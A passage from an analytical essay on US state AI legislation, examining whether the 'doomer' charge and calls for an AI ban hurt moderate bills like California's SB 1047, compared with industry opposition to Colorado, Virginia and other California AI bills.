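Simpson and colleagues expected that opponents could weaken the effect by convincing the public that the moderate and radical groups are one group, or close allies. The benefit to moderates should then shrink and might turn into harm. This is a prediction, since nobody in their experiments made such a claim.

The doomer charge is that kind of claim. An opponent who says that SB 1047 came from doomers, or serves their goals, implies that its sponsors and the campaigners for a ban are the same people. An opponent who says that the bill amounts to a ban, or will lead to one, also denies the difference between their policies. Anyone who accepts both claims will see no moderate option to support. Yudkowsky's article in TIME could therefore make SB 1047 look mild to a legislator who knew that the bill required no pause, but sinister to one who had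 heard only that Yudkowsky's friends were behind it.

Some signatories of the 2023 pause letter later supported SB 1047, and real connections like this make it easier for opponents to tie moderate bills to calls for a ban. Leicht raises a different objection, that ban advocates have no matching moderate wing. If so, calls for a ban can't make moderates look reasonable by contrast, because there are no moderates to compare with the ban advocates.

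Moderates can respond by publicly opposing the ban. Simpson and colleagues thought the effects they found might have been stronger if the moderate groups had openly distanced themselves from the radicals. A researcher could test this on AI at little cost. Participants would read about a group that wants companies to publish safety plans, and half of them would also read about a group that wants a ban. Some would then see an investor's claim that the two groups are the same, and others would see a statement by the moderate group opposing a ban. The results would show whether the investor's claim removes the benefit of contrast and whether the moderate group's statement restores it.

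The size of the radical group may matter too. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper, argues that weak radical groups make the center of a movement look moderate, while strong ones damage its credibility and confuse its message. The comparison is loose, because the paper's examples include Hamas and New York Radical Women, which have little in common with PauseAI. But if this holds for AI, PauseAI may have been most useful to moderates while it was small. The group says it has run on about $600,000 since 2023. A campaign that gains the support of senators and tens of thousands of signatures is closer to winning a ban, but it is also easier to mistake for the whole movement.

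### The argument from candor

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, written shortly before his 2025 book with Yudkowsky came out, Nate Soares of MIRI argued that listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and treat the belief accordingly. This reason for speaking openly does not depend on contrast. He recalled a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that a much bigger worry was that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, in a process that could start within three years.

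Soares's main political example is SB 1047. He had advised friends who helped draft the bill to be much more explicit about extinction and the need for strong rules. After the veto, one of them concluded that this advice had been wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker version might have passed. Soares concluded the opposite, citing Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would set America behind China, and JD Vance, who said that it would protect established technology companies. Soares took these remarks to mean that politicians had not understood the bill as a response to the threat of extinction. He argued that if its backers believed everyone might die, it would "practically be fishy" for them to request annual reports.

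Soares describes how a modest bill can attract suspicion when a sponsor's stated fear seems far larger than the rule they want. People look for another motive, such as regulatory capture or a hidden plan for a ban. But he understated what the bill did, describing it as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports and omitting its duty of reasonable care. For a supporter worried mainly about pathogens or cyberattacks, the bill's rules were roughly in proportion to the danger.

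The Center for AI Safety had also been open about its fear that AI could cause human extinction. Its 2023 statement on that risk protected it from accusations of hiding its fear, but gave opponents such as Reason something to quote against the bill.

Soares's evidence that candor works comes from early readers of the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said there was no time. The endorsements surprised even the friend who had worked on SB 1047. But the friend was still not sure that a bolder bill would have done better, because candor working in 2025 did not show that it would have worked in 2023. Soares also admitted that none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private had been willing to do so in public, which suggests that they still expected public praise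 to hurt them.

Elmore also wrote that most people do not expect someone to protect them from a dangerous technology by helping to build it, so they may suspect safety advocates inside AI companies of insincerity or regulatory capture. Two years later, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture.

In August 2025, Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, defended moderates on other grounds in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*. He argued that people who ask AI companies for cheap safety measures have to persuade well-informed staff, who will notice a bad argument, while people who campaign for drastic change mostly address an audience that knows little about AI and gives it little attention. The post is about how each kind of work affects advocates' own thinking, and it does not show which kind gets bills passed.

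Several replies were about candor, however. Yudkowsky wrote that moderates choose beliefs because they sound reasonable. Another commenter distinguished moderate beliefs from moderate strategies, since a person can hold an alarming view of AI and still ask for small steps. A third pointed out that people outside the companies can speak freely about them, while moderates have a relationship to protect. Shlegeris agreed that this was a constraint, though he said he could be blunt in private and fairly blunt in public. Bluntness in private does not reassure a legislator who suspects that safety advocates are holding something back.

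A PauseAI volunteer in the discussion, who had given up a career in machine learning, described radicals and moderates as a "pincer movement" in which the radicals prepare an audience for the moderates. The volunteer campaigned for a pause out of conviction, but found it reassuring that the campaign might help moderates even if that conviction was mistaken.

Moderates can't always be candid about their views and also draw a contrast with ban advocates. The contrast is strongest when they publicly reject a ban, but a moderate who privately wants one would have to say so to be candid, which would confirm the doomer charge in that person's case. Someone who fears extinction but thinks a pause would be unenforceable can do both by admitting the fear, explaining the objection to a pause and asking for safety tests. Someone who supports safety tests as a first step toward a halt has to either admit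 that goal and lose the contrast, or hide it.

### From public support to a legislator's vote

Even a reliable radical flank effect might not help a bill. Simpson and colleagues asked people how much they supported an organization and, in the climate experiment, whether they would attend its events or sign its petitions. In the animal experiment, radical tactics did not change people's answers on broader animal rights issues. In the climate experiment, the researchers found no sign that such tactics reduced support for climate policies, but reported no increase either. If AI followed the same pattern, the Center for AI Safety might become better liked without increasing support for its bill.

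Unlike the participants, legislators and governors hear from lobbyists on both sides, depend on donors, and have to anticipate how an opponent will describe their vote. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions largely decide the outcome. It predicts that American AI policy will favor the industry unless a large part of the public mobilizes. A small increase in goodwill toward moderate groups may therefore have no effect on the person who signs or vetoes the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 although a poll found that most Californians supported it.

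PauseAI says a member of the European Parliament told the group that she agreed with it but could not act without public support, which PauseAI wants to build. If it succeeds, voters who want a pause might push a cautious politician to back at least a safety bill. This argument does not depend on moderate bills looking reasonable next to a ban, but one politician's remark is weak evidence for it.

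The research on how politicians fare is less encouraging. Dasch and colleagues cite one study in which a Green party lost votes near sites of environmental sabotage, and another in which violent protests against racism moved white voters toward the Republicans. By contrast, *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* found that the group had not turned the public or policymakers against net zero policies, though its effect on support for the climate movement was less clear. All three studies concern disruptive or violent tactics, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a petition for a ban.

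Radicals could also influence a bill by frightening the industry. A company that expects a ban may accept audits to avoid it, much as the meat companies in Elmore's example make commitments to escape something worse. This could work without changing any legislator's opinion, but only if the company believed that a ban might pass. Contrast doesn't depend on that belief, since a hopeless demand can still make a smaller one look reasonable. The federal data center moratorium had only one Senate sponsor, so it gave companies little reason to bargain. Governor Hochul's moratorium in New York was a more credible threat, but a company could avoid it by building in another state.

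## The case that industry opposition did not depend on the doomer charge

Leicht and Elmore disagree about whether calls for a ban hurt or help moderate bills, but both think the calls matter. The calls matter much less if companies and investors would have fought the same bills anyway. In that case, SB 1047 had powerful opponents because it could have exposed them to costs and lawsuits, and the doomer charge was just an extra argument.

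In an August 2024 article carried by Local News Matters, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice attributed the backlash against SB 1047 to technology companies' worry about liability. He said they were not used to answering for the effects of their products and that "liability is alien to tech".

AI developers have four commercial reasons to oppose state AI laws. Thousands of other people and businesses may use a developer's model, so a law that makes the developer liable for their conduct exposes it to claims it can't predict. Open models increase this risk because the developer can't recall them. Compliance also costs money even if nobody sues, because someone has to write the assessments, notices and reports. And a company that sells across the country would rather follow one national rule than fifty state ones.

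The preference for a national rule is the hardest of these reasons to assess, because a company can cite it against any state bill, however mild, while hoping that Congress passes nothing. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reported that OpenAI's chief political strategist, Chris Lehane, called state lawmaking "reverse federalism". But OpenAI had asked California to toughen a state law it had once fought. Stan concluded that the company cared less about which government made the rules than about "who holds the pen".

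None of the four reasons concerns extinction. If they explain the opposition to SB 1047, bills on quite different subjects should have met similar resistance. Legislators in Connecticut, Colorado, Virginia and California considered five such bills in 2024 and 2025.

### One bill in two states

Colorado's SB 205 of 2024 dealt with algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people unfairly on grounds such as race, age or disability. It covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. According to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, developers had to document the risk of discrimination and report any significant risk they discovered to the state attorney general. Companies that used the systems had to manage those risks, review the systems every year, tell consumers when AI was making an important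 decision about them, and let them appeal.

The Colorado bill's author, state senator Robert Rodriguez, worked with Connecticut senator James Maroney on identical bills that other states could copy (Maroney's was SB 2). Neither bill had the kind of background that critics objected to in SB 1047. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that Colorado's bill "basically has its origins in model legislation written by an HR tech company". The company, Workday, said it had talked to legislators in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado, and congratulated the governor when he signed the bill.

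Business groups opposed Colorado's AI bill despite its business-friendly origin. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, called the process rushed and the requirements vague. It warned that people would appeal any decision they disliked, since they couldn't know whether discrimination had caused it. A local AI group with about 1,450 members also opposed the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that the national Consumer Technology Association had urged the governor to reject it.

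Sixteen organizations signed AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), a letter to Governor Jared Polis. The signatories included the trade group TechNet, several associations of lenders and payment companies, and the Colorado Hospital Association. They argued that existing laws already prohibited discrimination, that the bill created "a vast amount of new risk" for businesses, and that Colorado would be an outlier. They did not mention doomers, extinction or a plan to stop AI.

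Colorado was an outlier because Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, had threatened to veto SB 2. He said AI was hard to regulate when people were only beginning to understand it, and that "you shouldn't have one state doing it". SB 2 died when the legislature adjourned on 8 May 2024. Rodriguez went ahead without Connecticut, and his bill passed the Colorado House by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7.

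Polis had much the same worry as Lamont. He wrote in his signing letter that a "patchwork" of state rules could hold back innovation and competition. He still signed the bill on 17 May, because it would not take effect until February 2026, which left time to change it. In 2025 he backed the federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to Reason Foundation.

Colorado's law never took effect in its original form. Attempts to amend it failed in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The state moved the start date to 30 June 2026, and the law then faced a challenge in federal court, as Lowenstein Sandler notes. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which is due to take effect in January 2027. Rodriguez was one of its sponsors, and it had broad support in both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation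 bill to replace 2024 law*.

The changes closely match the commercial complaints. Legislators removed the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination (Ropes & Gray, 2026). They also dropped the required impact assessments and limited a developer's liability to uses it had intended, marketed or agreed to by contract, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The new law divides liability by each company's share of the fault, whereas under the old one a court could have made one company pay for harm that several had caused. The remaining provisions mostly cover transparency, record-keeping and consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

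Elon Musk's xAI challenged the state AI law in court. Enterprise DNA describes the case as a constitutional challenge and reports that the US Justice Department later joined it. Musk believes that AI might be catastrophic and had backed both the 2023 pause letter and SB 1047, so contempt for people who fear AI is an unlikely motive for the suit.

### "Woke AI" and "patchwork"

David Sacks attacked Colorado's law using the label "woke AI" rather than "doomer". In autumn 2025, MeriTalk reported that he had said on the All-In podcast that state legislatures were encouraging "woke AI". He argued that developers had to stop their systems from discriminating, and that discrimination could include any output with a worse effect on a protected group. The only way he could see to comply was to build "a new DEI layer" into the models, which he argued would distort their answers to everyone. DEI stands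 for diversity, equity and inclusion, which the Trump administration opposes.

Sacks had some basis for the middle step, since a developer could break Colorado's law without intending to discriminate. But the law covered tools that make or substantially influence decisions about things like loans and jobs. A bank could test whether its software rejected qualified applicants from one group more often, and correct it if so, without any chatbot having to change its answers about history or politics.

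Opponents who make the "woke AI" argument, like those who make the doomer charge, attribute a hidden purpose to the bill's authors ("That's the whole point of this Colorado law," Sacks said) and predict damage far beyond what the text requires. But the "woke AI" argument has a more partisan appeal. Sacks said on the podcast that leaving the field to Democratic states was "not something any Republican should want". Fear of doomers can appeal to investors and to legislators in either party.

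The label can explain only so much, because the sixteen organizations had made their case in May 2024, more than a year before the podcast. "Woke AI" may have added to the federal pressure on Colorado afterwards. Ropes & Gray attributes the replacement partly to federal scrutiny and partly to the governor's criticism. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions the Trump administration's attempts to override state AI laws and the European Union's decision to delay its own. But by then Polis had been asking for changes for two years.

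"Patchwork" appeared much earlier. The R Street Institute, which had published a letter against SB 1047, used it in *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*. Unlike "doomer" and "woke", the word implies nothing about motives, so a critic can apply it to a law that seems sensible. Sacks did this on the same podcast with SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to report on their safety measures. He said the law wasn't bad by itself, but that start-ups would struggle if every state set its own reporting rules and deadlines. He was harsher about Colorado's law, even though SB 53 is much closer in subject to SB 1047.

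### Virginia's milder bill

Virginia's HB 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, resembled Colorado's law. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, developers would have had to disclose the risks and limits of systems used for important decisions in education, employment, finance, health care and legal services, and try to prevent discrimination. Companies using the systems would have had to adopt a plan for managing the risks or follow an industry-supported framework.

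Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting "algorithmic discrimination"* (2025) says people regarded HB 2094 as friendlier to business than Colorado's law. Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* notes that it still passed both chambers only narrowly in February 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March, calling it a "burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework".

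The National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) reports that Youngkin put the cost to AI developers at nearly $30 million and said that start-ups and small businesses would suffer most. That total is less than a third of what it had to cost to train a single model before SB 1047 applied to it. But even a fairly small total can worry a governor who expects it to fall on small companies, and Youngkin could object for that reason without suspecting the bill's authors of wanting to stop AI.

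In *State Legislation on AI*, the Pelican Institute, a free-market think tank, praised his courage and warned of a "patchwork of state restrictions". The institute objected to making companies answer for the decisions of their AI systems, which is again a complaint about liability.

### Children's chatbots

California's AB 1064 of 2025 concerned companion chatbots, which simulate a sustained, humanlike relationship with the user. Parents had sued AI companies over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote the bill, and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media sponsored it. It barred anyone from offering a child such a chatbot unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms. The harms listed in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, an analysis for legislators, include encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered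 eating, engaging in sexual conversation, offering unsupervised therapy, and flattering a child's beliefs at the expense of accuracy or safety.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) led the opposition. In *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025), CCIA and four other groups, including TechNet and the state Chamber of Commerce, argued that the bill defined companion chatbots so loosely that the term covered nearly every chatbot. They expected lawyers to exploit the provision letting individuals sue. They also objected that the bill would require intrusive age checks, and argued that teenagers have a constitutional right to receive information.

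The groups also estimated that California could lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in taxes. They applied forecasts that AI will add 1 to 15 percent to the economy to the state's tax revenue of about $266 billion, and assumed that California would miss the main benefits of AI altogether. A bill about children's chatbots is unlikely to cause that. Their more modest case, in which 2,000 AI jobs leave the state, comes to about $44 million.

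Some of the investors who had fought SB 1047 also opposed AB 1064. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups led by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Over three months, the network spent more than $50,000 on over 90 online advertisements about California politics. It used more than two dozen of them to attack AB 1064, which it said would "hurt classrooms". In others it warned of "red tape" and asked legislators to stand with "Little Tech". The head of Y Combinator had dismissed SB 1047 by pointing to effective altruists. A year later, his firm's coalition had no effective altruists to point to and opposed AB 1064 in the name of students and teachers.

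The large companies spent far more. According to the Daily Journal, Google spent over $3 million on lobbying in Sacramento in 2025, and Meta spent nearly $5 million. Both listed AB 1064 among the bills they lobbied on, but the totals cover all their lobbying there. Bauer-Kahan said social media companies had spent more than $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session, a figure the Daily Journal found hard to verify.

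SB 243, a second bill on the same subject, is a better test of motive. It required companies to tell users they were talking to a chatbot if they might mistake it for a person, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, opposed both bills at first. They dropped their opposition to SB 243 after legislators weakened it, while Common Sense Media withdrew its support. TechNet and the American Innovators Network continued to oppose both. Changing position when the terms improve is how a company worried about cost and liability would behave.

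On 13 October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, after signing SB 243. He wrote that AB 1064 might "unintentionally lead to a total ban on the use of these products by minors". Lima-Strong (2025) pointed out in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that this echoed the industry's criticism. CCIA's coalition had told legislators that the bill "effectively BANS" people under 18 from using general-purpose AI.

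Opponents could therefore argue that a bill amounted to a ban without invoking doomers. The text of AB 1064 also supported this argument better than the text of SB 1047, which asked developers only for reasonable care. A chatbot that can discuss dieting might foreseeably encourage an eating disorder in some child, and under AB 1064 a company that couldn't rule this out would have to exclude children. But the bill threatened only one kind of product for one group of users, which was clearly not a halt to AI development.

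### Software that manages workers

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 7, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. Under its terms, set out in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 7*, employers would have had to tell workers when software helped make decisions about their pay, schedules, discipline or dismissal. They could not have relied solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone, and a worker could have asked once a year for a copy of the data behind such a decision. The bill passed the Senate 28 to 9 and the Assembly 45 to 17.

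CalChamber's *SB 7 (McNerney) Employment* (2025), the state Chamber of Commerce's request for a veto, carries the names of more than 50 other organizations. TechNet is one of them, but most are local chambers of commerce and ordinary employers, including grocers, hospitals, wine growers and car washes. The groups said that the bill covered simple scheduling software, that small businesses wouldn't know how the tools they bought worked, and that its protections for independent contractors made no sense.

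Opponents also had a figure from the consultancy Encina Advisors, which estimated in *SB 7, as amended, McNerney. Employment* (2025) that the bill would cost businesses between $524 million and $1.05 billion a year. The estimate assumed that workers would appeal 5 percent of decisions on promotions and bonuses and that 2 percent of employees would ask for their data. By September legislators had removed the right to appeal and limited data requests to data used for discipline and dismissal. The estimate no longer described the bill on Newsom's desk, but at least one opponent was still quoting it to him.

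Newsom also vetoed SB 7. According to Ogletree Deakins, he shared the bill author's concern about harm to workers but objected to "overly broad restrictions" and said the bill did not directly address misuse. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) adds that he thought forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency would partly cover the problem.

### "Doomerism" without extinction

One opponent did use the doomer charge against these two bills. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, asked Newsom to veto AB 1064, SB 7 and three bills on social media and age checks. In *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*, Lilly (2025) called the two AI bills "more of the same" after reminding the governor that he had vetoed SB 1047. Lilly wrote that they represented "the kind of AI doomerism entirely divorced from California's lived reality", and that signing them would mean "essentially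 barring the adoption of AI".

Lilly uses the word as broadly as Andreessen does, applying it to children's safety and workplace software. This makes the California comparison less clear-cut, since at least one lobbyist used the label against bills unrelated to extinction. But Lilly gave it one paragraph, after longer arguments about vagueness, cost and free speech. The CCIA and CalChamber letters, which many more organizations signed, do not contain the word. Newsom's stated reasons were about breadth and overlap.

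Business groups have since found a simpler substitute for the doomer charge. In April 2026, CalChamber called five California proposals "anti-AI" and said they would "overregulate and possibly ban" useful tools (CalChamber 2026). With that label, opponents can accuse a bill's supporters of hostility to AI without explaining where that hostility came from.

### Strength and success compared

| Bill | Main opponents | Main objections | Label | Outcome |
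|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 2 (2024) | The governor | Too early, and wrong for one state to act alone | None prominent | Died after a veto threat |
| Colorado SB 205 (2024) | Technology, finance and health groups | Liability, vague duties, lost investment | "Patchwork", later "woke AI" | Became law; replaced before it took effect |
| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | The governor and a free-market think tank | Compliance cost, harm to start-ups | "Patchwork" | Vetoed |
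| California AB 1064 (2025) | Technology groups and investors | Vague terms, lawsuits, free speech | A "ban"; "doomerism" from NetChoice | Vetoed |
| California SB 7 (2025) | Employers and chambers of commerce | Breadth, paperwork | "Doomerism" from NetChoice | Vetoed |

Opponents of all five bills got most of what they wanted, and the doomer charge could not have contributed to at least three of those results. This is good evidence that business groups will resist a state AI law, and often win, even without calls for a pause to use against it.

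The evidence is weaker that the fight over SB 1047 would have looked the same without the doomer charge. According to KQED, Silicon Valley's lobbying groups mostly kept their complaints about California's AI bills inside Sacramento in 2024, with SB 1047 the notable exception. Local News Matters reported that none of the dozens of AI bills in California that year had attracted more disdain from large companies, founders and investors. The doomer charge may have helped turn a lobbying dispute into a public one. The bill's subject may also have contributed, because SB 1047 regulated the industry's most valuable models and worried developers who built on open ones.

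Looking only at these five bills also makes opponents seem to win more often than they do, because people remember the fights that ended in a veto. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, counted six major technology bills that Newsom vetoed in 2025, but he signed many others, including the bill on social media warning labels that Lilly had asked him to veto in the same letter. A fair estimate of the industry's success would need to count every AI bill that companies opposed, including those that became law.

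The vetoes of SB 1047, AB 1064 and SB 7 are not independent tests either, because Newsom issued all three. They may reflect his caution more than the strength of business arguments across the country. Polis and Lamont, also Democrats, had similar reservations about state AI laws, so the pattern extends beyond California but still covers only a handful of governors.

### Where the comparison runs out

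The bills differ in ways that affect who opposes them and how strongly. SB 7 would have applied to almost every employer in California, so its opponents included a wine grower with no stake in frontier AI. SB 1047 covered only the most expensive frontier models. Its sponsors wanted to prevent disasters, while the union federation behind SB 7 wanted to protect workers and Common Sense Media, which backed AB 1064, wanted to protect children. Given these differences, it is most useful to compare how the same opponents responded to different bills, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator fought both SB 1047 and AB 1064.

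The doomer charge may even have been more useful to opponents of SB 1047 because the bill covered so few companies. An undecided legislator could hear objections to SB 7 from a hospital or a grocer in her own district. Few districts have a company that spends $100 million training a model, so opponents of SB 1047 had to give most legislators some other reason to care. They could say that start-ups depended on open models, or that extremists had written the bill.

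An argument can also change the outcome of a vote even if the opposition didn't depend on it. Suppose that 38 of the 80 members of the California Assembly oppose a bill because of its cost, and that the doomer charge persuades three more. The companies and the 38 members would have opposed the bill anyway, but it now has only 39 of the 41 votes it needs. To find such an effect, someone would have to ask the three members, or find votes that changed after they heard the charge. Both houses passed SB 1047, so in that case Newsom's reasons for vetoing it matter most.

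## Which arguments defeated California's SB 1047

Opponents of SB 1047 lost every floor vote in the California Legislature, and the bill died only because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Opponents could therefore have used an argument to defeat the bill by persuading Newsom, or to damage it earlier by persuading its author, Senator Scott Wiener, to weaken it. The doomer charge rarely appears in what they wrote to either man, though it is harder to establish what they said in private.

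### From 32–1 to a veto

Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023, five months before he introduced it. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024, with seven senators absent, according to *CA SB1047* on LegiScan, a site that tracks state legislation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose analysis gives the same Senate count, approved the bill by 8 votes to 0 on 18 June. The Assembly's judiciary committee approved it by 9 to 1 on 2 July.

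The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, with 15 members not voting, according to the roll call on the tracking site FastDemocracy, which names the 48 in favor. Press reports gave lower counts. CalMatters (2024) reported 48 to 15, and LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk* reported 41 to 9. These counts were probably taken before every member had voted. Forty-one is a bare majority of the 80 seats, so a reporter could already have written that the bill had passed.

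The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 votes to 9, up from one vote against the bill in May. At least one of the nine had supported the bill in May, since the original opponent and the seven senators absent from that vote could account for at most eight. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September.

Legislators could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly, and the 30 November deadline passed without an override.

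The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, by three to one among those who voted, after months of attacks on its supporters. Wiener had written on 11 August that certain opponents regularly called them doomers. The charge may have lost him some votes, perhaps among the 15 members who did not vote, but not enough to stop the bill.

Opponents had more success in weakening the bill's text. On 15 August Wiener removed the penalty of perjury and the planned Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator. He also replaced a requirement to give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk with the more familiar duty of reasonable care. These changes answered detailed objections that opponents had been making all summer about criminal liability, state power and vague wording.

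### What Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener

After Marc Andreessen's 2023 essays, his firm's formal objections to the bill are a good place to look for the doomer charge. On 2 August 2024, the firm sent Wiener a 14-page letter signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). It replied point by point to a letter from a month earlier, in which Wiener had disputed some of the firm's public claims about the bill.

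Ramaswamy did not mention doomers, a pause in AI development or human extinction. He told Wiener that he was "confident that your intentions are to protect the security of Californians", whereas Andreessen had given a very different account of why people want AI regulation. His one complaint about name-calling was that Wiener had described the firm as fearmongers.

Ramaswamy was a lawyer who wanted a senator to amend a bill, so he had good reason to be polite, and the firm may well have kept using the charge elsewhere. But he made a full case against SB 1047 without it, mostly about cost, liability and uncertainty.

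He argued that start-ups would have to hire expensive outside lawyers for work that large companies could give to their own staff. He called the bill's fines massive. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order a model shut down or deleted, and businesses that had built products on it might suddenly lose access. He added that auditors had no standard tests of AI safety to apply.

Ramaswamy also argued more broadly that the bill violated the Constitution by burdening trade between states far more than it benefited California, and that it was unnecessary because federal law already made it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks.

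The argument from existing criminal law works only if the threat of punishment deters people. Someone prepared to release a pathogen may not care about one more criminal charge, and will not have the money to compensate the victims. SB 1047 put a duty on the developer because the developer can test a model before anyone else gets it. Opponents thought the duty was misplaced because a developer cannot foresee everything that strangers will do. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a letter opponents sent after the bill was amended, called this the bill's fundamental problem: "it regulates model development instead of misuse." Many of the more technical complaints stem from the same disagreement.

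Ramaswamy came closest to the doomer charge in his predictions about the bill's effects. He warned that the Frontier Model Division could redefine which models the law covered after January 2027, with no limits on its discretion. He also expected developers to leave California, and feared that some of the work would go to China. Neither prediction meant that the bill would stop AI development, since companies that moved to Texas to avoid the rules would still be building frontier models there.

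### Jail, start-ups and the shutdown duty

The two sides also disagreed about what the bill said, and some of these disputes have answers.

The claim that founders could go to jail attracted the most attention. Andreessen Horowitz had publicly warned that the bill exposed founders and their start-ups to lawsuits and sometimes to prosecution. Wiener called this misleading. Ramaswamy replied that the draft required developers to sign a certificate, under penalty of perjury, describing a model's possible harms and the risk that their safeguards would fail.

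Ramaswamy was right that the draft carried a criminal penalty, but he also acknowledged that perjury in California requires a person to act willfully and to know the relevant facts. A founder could have been prosecuted for lying in the certificate but would have had a good defense for an honest mistake about what a model might do. Ramaswamy's warning that officers might be criminally liable for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood" does not fit the standard he had just described. Wiener's amendments of 15 August removed the perjury clause, so anyone who raised it after that date was describing an old draft.

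Ramaswamy's claim that the bill would cover start-ups was weaker. Wiener had pointed out that the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Ramaswamy replied that many AI start-ups had raised more than that from investors. But the minimum applied to the cost of the computing power used to train a single model. A start-up that raised $150 million and spent it on salaries, data and several smaller training runs would have stayed well below the minimum.

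He also counted at least three existing models above a limit of 3 × 10^25 operations, including Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, and predicted that the number would at least triple within a year. But that limit came from the bill's clause on fine-tuning and applied to further training of models the bill already covered. The companies had built the three models he named from scratch, and the limit for such models was 10^26 operations, more than three times as high. His count therefore did not measure how many models the bill covered.

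Ramaswamy compared SB 1047's long-term effect to that of American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" slower than a modern phone. A limit on computing power alone does go out of date in this way, but SB 1047 also set a minimum cost of $100 million. Once 10^26 operations cost less than that, the bill would no longer have covered a model trained with them.

He had found a real gap in the draft he was reading, which set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. The final bill set a minimum of $10 million.

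The shutdown requirement caused similar confusion. Ramaswamy read the draft as requiring developers to be able to shut down every covered model, including those outside their control. Wiener denied this, and the final text supports him. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described developers' duty as applying to "the AI models they directly control". Opponents still had a reasonable complaint about the earlier wording, which legislators narrowed after open-source developers objected.

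Ramaswamy also worried that a kill switch would give hackers a way in, like a back door in encryption. This is hard to accept for a model that runs on the developer's own machines, because the developer can stop it by turning those machines off. He also wrote that companies would have to build the switch into every model, since they could not know before training whether the law would cover it. But the bill's threshold was $100 million in training costs, and few companies would spend that much without planning to, so they would probably know in advance.

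The argument about new liability was more even. Wiener had said that developers could already be sued for the harm they caused. Ramaswamy answered that contracts between developers and users usually rule out negligence claims over purely financial losses. That is a fair point about customers, but people killed by a pathogen or a cyberattack on a hospital would normally have no contract with the developer. SB 1047 was mainly about such mass-casualty harms, so his answer covered only part of the dispute.

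### Lofgren's letter and Wiener's reply

On 7 August Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. She objected that it addressed "hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks", such as misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes made without consent, environmental damage and lost jobs.

Lofgren was attacking a belief about risk rather than a demand for a ban, so her objection shouldn't be counted as an example of the doomer charge, even though "doomer" originally meant someone who expects catastrophe. A legislator can reject a bill because extinction from AI seems far-fetched, without having heard of PauseAI or suspecting that the bill's author wants to stop AI. Lofgren's list suggests that she wanted lawmakers to deal with different harms.

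The distinction affects who could have helped the bill by acting differently. If legislators disliked SB 1047 because Yudkowsky had called for a worldwide shutdown, campaigners for a ban had hurt it. But if they objected because they did not believe AI posed a risk of extinction, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, which did not ask for a pause, would have caused the same trouble.

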